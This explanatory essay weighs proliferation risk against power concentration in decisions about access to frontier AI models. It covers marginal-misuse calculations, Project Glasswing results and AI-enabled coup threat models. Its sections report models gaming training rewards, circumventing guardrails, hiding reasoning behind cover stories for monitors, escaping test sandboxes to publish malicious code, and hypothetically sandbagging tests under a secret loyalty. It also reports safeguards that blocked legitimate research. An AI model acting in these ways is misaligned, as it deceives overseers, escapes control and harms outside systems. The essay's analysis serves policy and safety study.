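# Broader Access to Frontier AI Models: Proliferation Risk versus Concentration of Power

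## What developers hold back and what broader access means

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models and are known as frontier developers. Their staff use a new model before anyone else. Some models reach the public weeks or months later, some go only to selected organizations, and some never leave the company.

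The debate over whether and how soon to let more people use the strongest models is about two dangers. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, to more people or organizations. Power concentration means that a few people gain so much power that others can no longer check them. Wider access tends to increase the danger of proliferation and reduce the danger of power concentration.

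### From training to public release

A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then trains it further to carry out tasks, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model, so some of the risk begins as soon as the file exists, before anyone uses the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, made this point in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A developer can end the risk from public use by taking a model offline, but the weights remain on its servers and could still be stolen.

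Developers often start using a model internally before its training is over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. The work is mostly coding, research, testing and producing training data for later models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) prefer a wider definition that includes any model doing this kind of sensitive work inside a developer, even if customers can use it too. The difference matters because a company can run its own copy of a public model with weaker safeguards, broader permissions and direct access to the company's code and training systems. Insiders (the executives, staff or officials who can use a developer's internal models) may then have an advantage even when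 the public nominally has the same model.

A developer may then give a few outsiders access. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in March that Anthropic was testing a new model, Mythos, with "early access customers". The public learned of the model only because the company had left draft announcements in an unsecured data store. Such arrangements have since become common and are known as trusted access. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists three examples from the first five months of 2026: Mythos, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind.

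Public release is the last stage, and not every model reaches it. Developers can also withdraw access they have already given. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull both Fable, a widely available model, and the trusted-access version of Mythos.

### What "access" can mean

People who argue about access often mean different things by it. The most familiar kind is use through a monitored service, where the user types a request, the model runs on the developer's computers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can log use, block dangerous requests, and cut users off. It does this through safeguards, which are the model's training to refuse, the filters around the model, and the monitoring of users.

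A developer can give less access than that by selling only a finished product, such as a research assistant or a coding tool, without direct access to the underlying model. Outsiders learn less about a model when they can use it only through such products, as Buck and Anders note in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

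A developer can also give some users broader access. Some get a version with fewer safeguards, because a security researcher trying to find a flaw may make the same request as a criminal trying to exploit it. The most permissive version is a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse anything. Fine-tuning access goes further by letting users train the model on their own examples, which can add a skill but can also make the model less likely to refuse requests. An auditor may need to study the model's internals, the calculations between question and answer, to look for goals or loyalties that its answers do not reveal. The developer can allow all of this on its own machines and withdraw permission later.

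Access to a model's weights differs from other kinds of access because nobody can take the weights back. The recipient can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download, are no longer far behind closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

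Computing power matters for all of these. Two organizations may have the same permission to use a model, but if one can afford to run a million copies and the other only a hundred, they do not have the same capability in any sense that matters for power.

### The gap in late 2026

For *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, and many employees no longer believe that such models can be released safely. Mills also reports that researchers have found the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the models have become better at gaming the rewards used to train them, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails.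 The most advanced have reportedly shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a cover story for the humans who monitor it.

Some of what unreleased models can do is publicly known, as is some of the damage they have done. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills attributes several of the industry's most alarming safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

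Inside the two companies, the sources said, people are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Some want to stop training new ones. Others would keep the models inside the leading companies and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. By that reasoning, developers can't assume that withholding a model is the cautious choice.

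Neither quoted reply denies the gap. But Mills's account rests on anonymous sources and contains no measurements, and "far more powerful" could mean many things. The best public numbers are older and concern a single model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviewed the company's figures. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the strongest model the company then offered to outsiders.

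Model 2 was slightly ahead or well ahead, depending on the measure, and its bigger lead was in AI research, the work that matters most to a developer. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates the model's ability, because Anthropic had no reason to refine its other skills. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains with no intention of releasing, so the company was not necessarily hoarding it.

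The gap can also be measured in time. Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished the first phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Competition then pushed companies to release sooner. Before the reports of late 2026, Buck guessed that everything an employee learns at work was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That estimate doesn't include the benefit of being able to use the model. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay leaves an outsider twice as far behind.

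Buck and Anders expected the gap to shrink for a while, then widen once some company's models sped up its research so much that it no longer felt pressure from its rivals. Mills's report fits the predicted widening, although the people Mills spoke to gave safety, not a comfortable lead, as the reason for holding models back.

Outsiders are poorly placed to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents the main conclusions about risk from evaluators with unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic is also less sure than it was, and conceded in its August report that its most concrete tests no longer detect increases in its models' capabilities.

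### Four cases

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) reduce the dilemma to who has a given dangerous capability: no one, one actor, several trusted actors, or everyone. They meant AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they considered far beyond existing systems in April 2025.

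Misuse risk depends mostly on how many people and organizations can use a capability and on how bad the worst of them is. A single holder might be malicious, or careless enough to let it be stolen, and each additional vetted holder adds another such chance. Giving everyone access adds by far the most risk, because terrorists and hostile governments then have the capability too.

Coup risk depends on how much stronger the plotters are than the people who would stop them, so it does not climb in this way. If nobody has the model, there is no advantage to exploit. The advantage is largest when a single group has exclusive access, because it can plan, hack or design weapons with tools that nobody else can match, and perhaps nobody else can even follow what it is doing. Davidson and colleagues strongly recommend against exclusive access. If auditors, legislators and rival institutions have the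 same tools, they can detect and resist the plotters. If everyone has them, most of the remaining advantage disappears, apart from whatever comes from owning more computers.

Both risks are lowest when no one has the capability, but Davidson and colleagues specify that the guardrails must be impossible to circumvent. Otherwise, one actor could get around them and become the sole holder, which is the worst case for a coup. An internal-only model does not come close to meeting that condition, because its users all work for one company and some of them may be able to run it without safeguards. A policy of never releasing frontier models therefore leaves one actor with the capability, rather than no one, unless the developer restricts its own leadership as strictly as its customers.

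For capabilities too dangerous to publish, the Forethought paper recommends the third case. Its trusted actors include auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and several parties would monitor each of them. These actors would get the same level of access as the company's executives and the head of state. Lesser access would leave the imbalance in place.

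How widely to share a capability depends on what it is, and they think most can be made public with negligible risk. Access to military capabilities should stay limited, with more than one government body overseeing it. Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, and more widely once those people have patched the worst vulnerabilities. Employees and auditors should both have access to AI research capabilities, so that nobody can build a hidden loyalty into a model without others being able to find it. Strategic capabilities should usually be available to everyone.

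This is sensible, but a general-purpose model has all of these abilities at once. A developer needs safeguards to offer the model's strategic abilities while withholding its hacking abilities, so the scheme works only as well as those safeguards do. "Several trusted actors" is also a broad category that could mean three auditors or three hundred companies.

Critics of wider or earlier access make three objections. The first is that every new holder of a model could misuse it. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. The second is that access helps competitors catch up, because they can study the model, use it in their own research, or train their own models on its outputs (distillation). Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate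 other developers. The third is that earlier release leaves less time for testing, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

The opposing worry is about the insiders. METR wrote in 2025 that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use incredibly powerful AI systems. Vetting outsiders does not remove this worry, because somebody has to do the vetting. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* distinguishes the risk from what the model can do from the risk over who decides which people and institutions get to use it.

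## How exclusive access gives insiders power

Davidson and colleagues worry most about one person or small group having exclusive access to a dangerous capability, because they think that holder could use it to take control of a country. They argue that AI that outperforms the best human experts would do much of the work for which coup plotters have always needed other people, and that only a few people are likely to have the best of this AI. Both claims are necessary to the argument, because exclusive access to a mediocre model gives little power and even a very capable model gives no advantage if everyone has it.

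### What a sole holder could do

People plotting to seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and any of these people can refuse or reveal the plot. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this need for human help. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an expert-level model, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. The copies would work around the clock, and each might do a month's thinking in a day.

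An army or a government might replace its staff with AI systems that openly obey one leader, or a developer might secretly train a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its users. Both become most dangerous once governments and armies have handed much of their work to AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous earlier, because people plotting to seize power can use the model themselves.

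A group with a monopoly on weapons research could design autonomous weapons without hiring engineers who might blow the whistle. A group with a monopoly on hacking could seize the army's existing drones and robots, or break into military communications and convince officers that a coup has already succeeded. Superhuman strategy and persuasion would help a leader win elections, choose allies and find loopholes in a constitution. Skill at AI research improves all the other skills, and an executive could use it to hide loyalties in later models.

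Rivals' access works as a check because each of these is an advantage over somebody else. A hacker depends on flaws that the defenders haven't found, and defenders with an equally good model can find and patch them first. A hidden loyalty lasts only as long as auditors miss it, and they are more likely to miss it if their tools are weaker than the developer's. A constitutional manoeuvre is less likely to work if the opposition's lawyers anticipated it. The check is weakest for weapons. A legislature with a model that can design drones is not much safer from somebody else's drones, although its experts may recognize a weapons program sooner.

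### How access narrows

Frontier AI was already a small field in April 2025. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and Davidson and colleagues expected the field to shrink. They cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organizations can pay. Developers also spend enormous sums before they have any customers and very little to serve each new one, which is typical of a natural monopoly. If one company automates its research first, it may pull away from the others. A government might also merge the competing projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. The leader could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

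The paper's own figures weaken the argument from cost. Spending at the frontier rises about 2.5-fold a year, but the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so poorer developers can often match a capability a year or two later. The number of developers near the frontier had also grown in recent years. High costs therefore give the leader a head start, which is dangerous only if a year or two is long enough to do something that others can't undo.

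Access can also narrow inside a company, even one with strong competitors. Many employees can use the best models today, often with few safeguards. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to restrict the more dangerous capabilities even for their own staff. A chief executive could still demand an unmonitored version, arguing that monitoring slows work down or creates legal liability, and a head of state could do the same in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either. Senior people can also direct more computing power to their own projects.

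Automation would narrow access further. Researchers now need powerful models to do their jobs, but a company whose AI does the research would not need to give them access or employ them. If it cut them off, it would lose the people best placed to notice a plot. Outsiders might not know how capable the company's internal models were, since in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose this. A model with a secret loyalty could even deliberately underperform on tests to look weaker than it is.

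### Why the same delay becomes more valuable

While models improve slowly, a delay of a few months leaves outsiders only slightly behind, but Davidson thinks it could soon leave them far behind. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone produces three years' worth of progress at recent rates. About three years separated the release of GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, from that of ChatGPT. With such rapid progress, a company with a four-month lead would be about as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2.

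The 40% is best read as a rough sign that such a jump is a serious possibility, since Davidson has since accepted that the uncertainty is wider than the modeling suggested. Commenters on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a later and fuller treatment, argued that software might have much more room to improve than the model allowed. Davidson agreed that this was a fair criticism. More room for improvement would raise the odds of a very dramatic acceleration, while a shortage of computing power could lower them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that some algorithmic advances only help in larger training runs, so automated researchers might run short of chips while they still have ideas to test. The article calls the evidence for this bottleneck shaky and leaves the net effect open.

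*Model access for third-parties* (Nardo, 2026), a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for the resulting gap between insiders and outsiders. It defines "uplift" as how many times faster AI lets people do software research. If U(T) is the uplift from the best internal model at time T, and outsiders get each model δ months late, then the insiders' advantage is U(T) divided by U(T − δ). This ratio stays constant if uplift grows by the same factor every month, but rises if that factor increases, even when the delay stays the same.

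Every figure below is a projection. The last two columns divide the insiders' uplift by the outsiders'.

| Projected date and milestone | Insiders | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind | Advantage at 3 months | Advantage at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: Automated Coder | 2.8x | 2x | 1.5x | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029: AI that matches top experts | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9 | 25 |
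| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20 | 190 |

An Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is an AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At an 84x speedup, a year of ordinary software research takes a little over four days, and at 1,700x it takes about five hours. In May 2029, outsiders have the 84x speedup that insiders had in February. Nardo puts question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028 and summarizes the whole range as an advantage that grows from 2x to 60x.

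Nardo thinks the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will spend much of their time on work that AI speeds up less than software research. The outsiders here are safety researchers, auditors and similar groups. Nardo deliberately leaves out the public, governments and rival companies, so the table is only indirect evidence about power. Someone who can do software research twenty times faster than an auditor could be many versions ahead in the tools the auditor would have to understand, but would not be twenty times better at staging a coup.

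The numbers come from the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool whose makers also wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The first row matches the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo moved the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such dates are sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes the criticism that one parameter could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and METR's researcher doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely.

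The forecasters revised the model in August, after Nardo's post. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they now rely most on how much AI speeds up coding. They also count the time a developer needs to retrain a model before it benefits from a new algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A slower takeoff should shrink the gaps in the table. If the climb from 2.8x to 84x took twelve months instead of eight, the average advantage from a three-month lead during the climb would fall from about 3.6 to about 2.3. But the milestones may come sooner. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quoted output from the revised model that put the Automated Coder in October or November 2027. All these dates assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible.

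Present-day uplift is tiny by comparison, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding in August was 2x. A METR study had found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x in an April survey. These figures cover only coding, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Kokotajlo estimates that an Automated Coder would speed up coding about twentyfold but research as a whole only 2.8 times, because coding is just one part of research.

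One AI Futures Project reader also objected that however much AI speeds up programmers, the speedup does not show that it can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so the speedup is a fair proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. The distinction matters for power as well as forecasting, because executives can shut out their staff only once AI can do the work without them.

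### Five causes of an access gap

The most severe of the five causes Nardo lists is that developers may never release their best models, or may release them only to a few partners, such as the military. Nardo thought it more likely than not that no company would widely release a superhuman AI researcher before reaching superintelligence. The second cause is delayed release. Nardo expected delays to lengthen as governments became more involved in release decisions and models needed more vetting, although a company that needs revenue has reason to move faster.

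Third, safeguards may restrict outsiders but not insiders. Nardo doubted that safeguards would make much difference, but several people who replied had already found that they did. One said that cyber safeguards had been a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who does strategy research at Forethought, said that Anthropic's Fable model blocked this work "reasonably often". A METR employee wrote that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would badly damage METR's ability to measure AI research skills. METR has said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for an evaluation, but Nardo pointed out that permission to study a model may not include permission to use it for one's own research.

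Fourth, outsiders may have permission to use a model but too little money, or may run into usage limits. Nardo was not very worried about this, expecting philanthropists to have billions of dollars to spend on AI labor if developers charged no markup. The last cause is elicitation, which means fine-tuning and other techniques that get the best performance out of a model. Insiders can do more of it, but Nardo expected a model that a company had tuned for its own work to do well at most other work too.

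One respondent warned that employees of the leading developer might themselves lose access at the most important time, perhaps to a secret group of colleagues, and that it would be better to fight for broad access before then. Davidson and colleagues describe the same narrowing of access.

### Can insiders use their lead?

Davidson and colleagues argue that coups have sometimes needed very few people. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. These plotters succeeded because nobody stopped them. Although executives with a superhuman model have no army, and nobody would have to obey a new government they announced, a group with a big enough lead in hacking might take control of a small military force and keep the rest from acting.

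Ghana and Dahomey were young states, however, and the paper notes that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted coup, because soldiers stay loyal and expect others to do the same. Machines would first have to replace many of those soldiers. Of the four military routes to power in the paper, three work only if the armed forces have already deployed autonomous systems widely. The fourth is a secret build-up of new weapons, which requires factories and materials. A twentyfold lead in software research does not speed up factories by the same factor. The paper also recommends close oversight of any factory that could switch to making weapons.

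Money is less of an obstacle. A leading AI company already has a lot of it, and Davidson and colleagues expect advanced AI to attract trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. Legitimacy is much harder to get. A superhuman AI adviser can't make a company's chief executive commander-in-chief, so exclusive access is probably worth more to someone who already holds high office, such as a president. With few robots, that person could use it to win large majorities, prosecute opponents selectively and weaken courts or electoral commissions while keeping up a plausible excuse.

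That seems the more plausible route, at least in the next few years, but how much power it would give insiders is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't clear how far AI can outperform people at politics. Political feedback is slow and ambiguous, and a model may not become brilliant at politics just by thinking for longer in a data center. Their advice to share strategic capabilities is therefore a precaution, which they think carries little risk.

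Companies may never keep their best models to themselves, because they need customers. A commenter asked Nardo how developers could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Nardo agreed that they would probably go on releasing them, and gave only about a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last that almost anyone could buy. But Nardo also suggested that developers could hold models back if they found new users for existing ones, showed the unreleased ones to investors in private demonstrations, or got money from a government. Another commenter suggested that companies could keep refining smaller models for sale while using the largest only internally. They could also earn income from the products built on internal models that Mills described.

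Commercial pressure is a good reason to doubt that developers will withhold everything for long. It does less to prevent a delay of three or six months, which is all the table assumes, and it doesn't stop an executive from using an unmonitored copy of a model that the public can also buy. It would also weaken if a government merged the leading companies, because the merged project would have no competitors to lose customers to.

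Even if outsiders get the same model, they can't see what insiders are asking it to do. An auditor with a perfect copy can learn what a plot might involve, but needs other evidence, such as usage logs and training data, to know whether anyone has begun one. A plot may be easier to resist than to detect, at least if it relies on hacking, because defenders can patch a flaw without knowing who would have exploited it. But they need enough computing power to keep up.

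Sharing could even backfire if the model has a secret loyalty. The model might deliberately perform worse for people it isn't loyal to, or give them subtly bad advice, and they would trust it because they believed they had the same tool as the insiders. As a safeguard, Davidson and colleagues propose keeping several independent developers near the frontier, so that institutions can use one company's models to monitor another's. This is one of their main reasons for opposing a single centralized project.

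A leader determined to seize power may be able to dismantle such protections one by one. But Davidson and colleagues suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, and they think that denying people that chance might prevent most attempts.

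## How much misuse risk a vetted outside organization adds

Auditors and rival institutions can check insiders much better if they can use comparable models, but any of them might misuse a model or let somebody else get at it. How much danger one more organization adds depends on what would have happened anyway. Marginal misuse risk is the expected harm that a grant of access adds, compared with what would happen without the grant. For one organization over one year, the calculation is:

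marginal misuse risk = (P₁ − P₀) × H − D

P₁ is the chance of serious misuse if the organization gets access, and P₀ is the chance if it doesn't. H is the harm serious misuse would do. D is the harm the organization would prevent by using the model for defense, excluding harm it could have prevented with the tools it already had. If the result is negative, granting access makes people safer on balance.

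This formula simplifies. A better model may make an attack more damaging as well as more likely, in which case P₁ and P₀ each need their own value for H. Nobody can measure any of these quantities well. But the formula helps locate disagreements, because people who argue about access often assume different values of P₀ or D.

### What would happen without access

The misuse risk a vetted organization adds depends on how much more its access would help a criminal than what is already available. Criminals already have scanning software, published attack code, other criminals for hire and every public AI model. If an employee of a vetted company wants to break into a bank, and a public model would help almost as much as the restricted one, the company's access adds little risk.

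Public models set a high baseline for some tasks. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognize several of the software flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Public models are also useful for defense, so the defensive benefit of a restricted model is only what it adds beyond them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that businesses used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

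The developer's own staff can use the model whether or not outsiders can, so the risk they pose is part of both P₁ and P₀ and cancels out in the subtraction. It does give a sense of scale, since a developer that trusts 2,000 employees with a model can hardly argue that 20 auditors pose an unacceptable risk. But an outsider who is no riskier than an employee still adds as much risk as hiring one more employee would.

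### How a vetted organization could cause harm

An organization's leaders might decide to use the model against someone. A security firm could hack targets for paying clients, or a government agency could pass a defensive tool to colleagues who attack other countries. Vetting, contracts and the threat of losing access are the most direct safeguards against this kind of misuse. Monitoring helps less, because legitimate and harmful requests can look alike.

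A rogue employee could misuse the model. Vetting a company reveals little about its individual employees, so the useful controls are a short list of named users, a second person's approval for the riskiest tasks, and monitoring. Some business customers don't let the developer keep records of their use, which makes misuse hard to investigate afterwards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for such customers that automatically checks for misuse without retaining any data.

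An outsider could also steal an account, however well-intentioned the organization is. Strong login checks, approved devices, spending caps and alerts about unusual use help protect against this. In June 2026 Anthropic required every new recipient of Mythos to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The thief wouldn't get the model's weights, so the developer could end the misuse by closing the account, provided it noticed.

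The remaining route to misuse is carelessness. A company that scans its own software ends up with a list of unpatched flaws, and perhaps working attacks that prove the flaws are real. Anyone who obtains that list can do damage without using the model, so the developer's monitoring won't detect it. Encryption, short retention periods and limits on who can see the results reduce this danger.

An organization can also be careless with the model itself. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) describes four security tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. In three incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed, models gained access to real organizations' systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude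 Autonomous Hack*). *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that a model also caused harm outside its test during a UK government evaluation. None of these incidents required a malicious user. The control that matters here is isolating the test from the internet, and vetting organizations only for bad intentions would not check for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is considering giving a software company access to a model that is good at hacking. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance that somebody causes serious harm by a given route within a year. The figures without access are not zero, because the same people could do something similar with public tools.

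| Route | With access | Without access | Added by access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate decision by the company | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Rogue employee | 0.10% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Stolen account | 0.20% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Carelessness | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Total | 0.47% | 0.15% | 0.32% |

If serious misuse would do $1 billion of harm, access adds 0.32% of that, or $3.2 million a year, in expected harm. But if the company's software is widely used, and fixing the flaws the model finds would cut the yearly chance of an equally bad attack through that software from 2% to 1.5%, access also prevents $5 million a year in expected harm. The marginal misuse risk is then −$1.8 million a year, so the developer should grant access.

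Changing one assumption can easily reverse this result. If the company fixes only a fifth of the flaws, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the grant prevents $1 million of harm but adds $2.2 million of risk. Better logins that cut the added risk of a stolen account from 0.15% to 0.05% would reduce expected harm by $1 million, whether or not the company fixes anything. In this example, vetting the character of the company's leaders more closely could reduce it by at most $100,000.

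If someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model halfway through the year, the company's access adds almost nothing to the risk in the second half, and the added harm falls to about $1.6 million. The defensive benefit also falls, because the company could then use the open-weight model instead. But whatever it fixed in the first six months is already safe when attackers get the new model.

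### What Mythos's partners found and fixed

The best evidence about D comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to let organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the weaker Opus 4.6. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

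A US official confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered weaknesses in classified US systems during an authorized government exercise (Constantin, 2026).

Finding a flaw prevents no harm until somebody fixes it, and fixing has lagged behind finding. Anthropic itself used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read these projects' code, and volunteers often maintain it. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Six security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

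Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, found the data suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold the details, since security researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that attackers can't use it before a fix exists. Anthropic also expected many more patches within that period.

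Patches came slowly. As the project neared its fifth month, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's total of 26,153 findings with its public ledger and counted 202 fixes. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, couldn't reconcile the two counts. The ledger also showed that Claude had overrated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe.

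Maintainers had fixed 202 flaws, about 9% of the roughly 2,300 that the ledger listed as reported or fixed. That is less than 1% of all the findings, but this lower figure understates the program's results because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to anyone. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic reports to other people, so it is weak evidence of how much the partners fixed, since they can fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws, more than the ledger's total.

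How much access helps defense depends heavily on who gets it. A company with its own code and paid engineers can quickly fix the flaws it finds. An organization that finds flaws in other people's software may mostly add to the maintainers' backlog, and until they catch up, it holds a large collection of unpatched flaws that someone could steal.

### The unauthorized access to Mythos

A small group was using Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the program. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this two weeks later, citing documents and a person familiar with the matter. The users belonged to a private online forum, and one of them was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. According to Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access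 to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

The weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers. The reports don't attribute the problem to any of the companies Anthropic had vetted to receive Mythos, so vetting those companies more carefully would probably not have helped. Some of this risk may belong in P₀, because a developer that gives no outsiders access still has contractors and vendors.

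David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, nevertheless saw the incident as a natural result of sharing. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. He also believed that China must already have the model if an online forum did, but he was inferring this from how easy the access had been.

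One incident is not enough to estimate a rate, but it suggests that the figure in the "stolen account" row of a table like the one above shouldn't be tiny. It also suggests that misuse can continue for a while, since the group reportedly still had access two weeks after it began. Nobody in this group launched an attack, but a criminal gang with the same access might have behaved very differently.

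### How much better was Mythos at hacking?

The harm such a breach could do depends on how far Mythos was ahead of what the intruders could already use. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished the skill of finding a software flaw from the skill of writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

Mythos Preview showed a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. On an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen security tests, it was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI traced part of the confusion to tests of an earlier version of Mythos, and part to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

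The evidence on finding flaws was ambiguous. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more simply because they looked much harder. Mythos reported five supposed flaws in curl, a widely used and heavily audited program whose maintainers had already run several other AI tools on it. Only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low.

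The clearest gain was in writing working exploits, the skill attackers need most, which counts against sharing. But the same skill helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and so saves engineers time on false alarms. Epoch AI thought much of Mythos's advantage probably came from this ability to confirm flaws. Because few people are available to check and fix flaws, confirming them could help defenders more than a longer list of flaws would.

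Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype. If everyone had these abilities, defenders would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model keeps its abilities scarce only until somebody else releases something similar. An open-weight release ends the scarcity for good.

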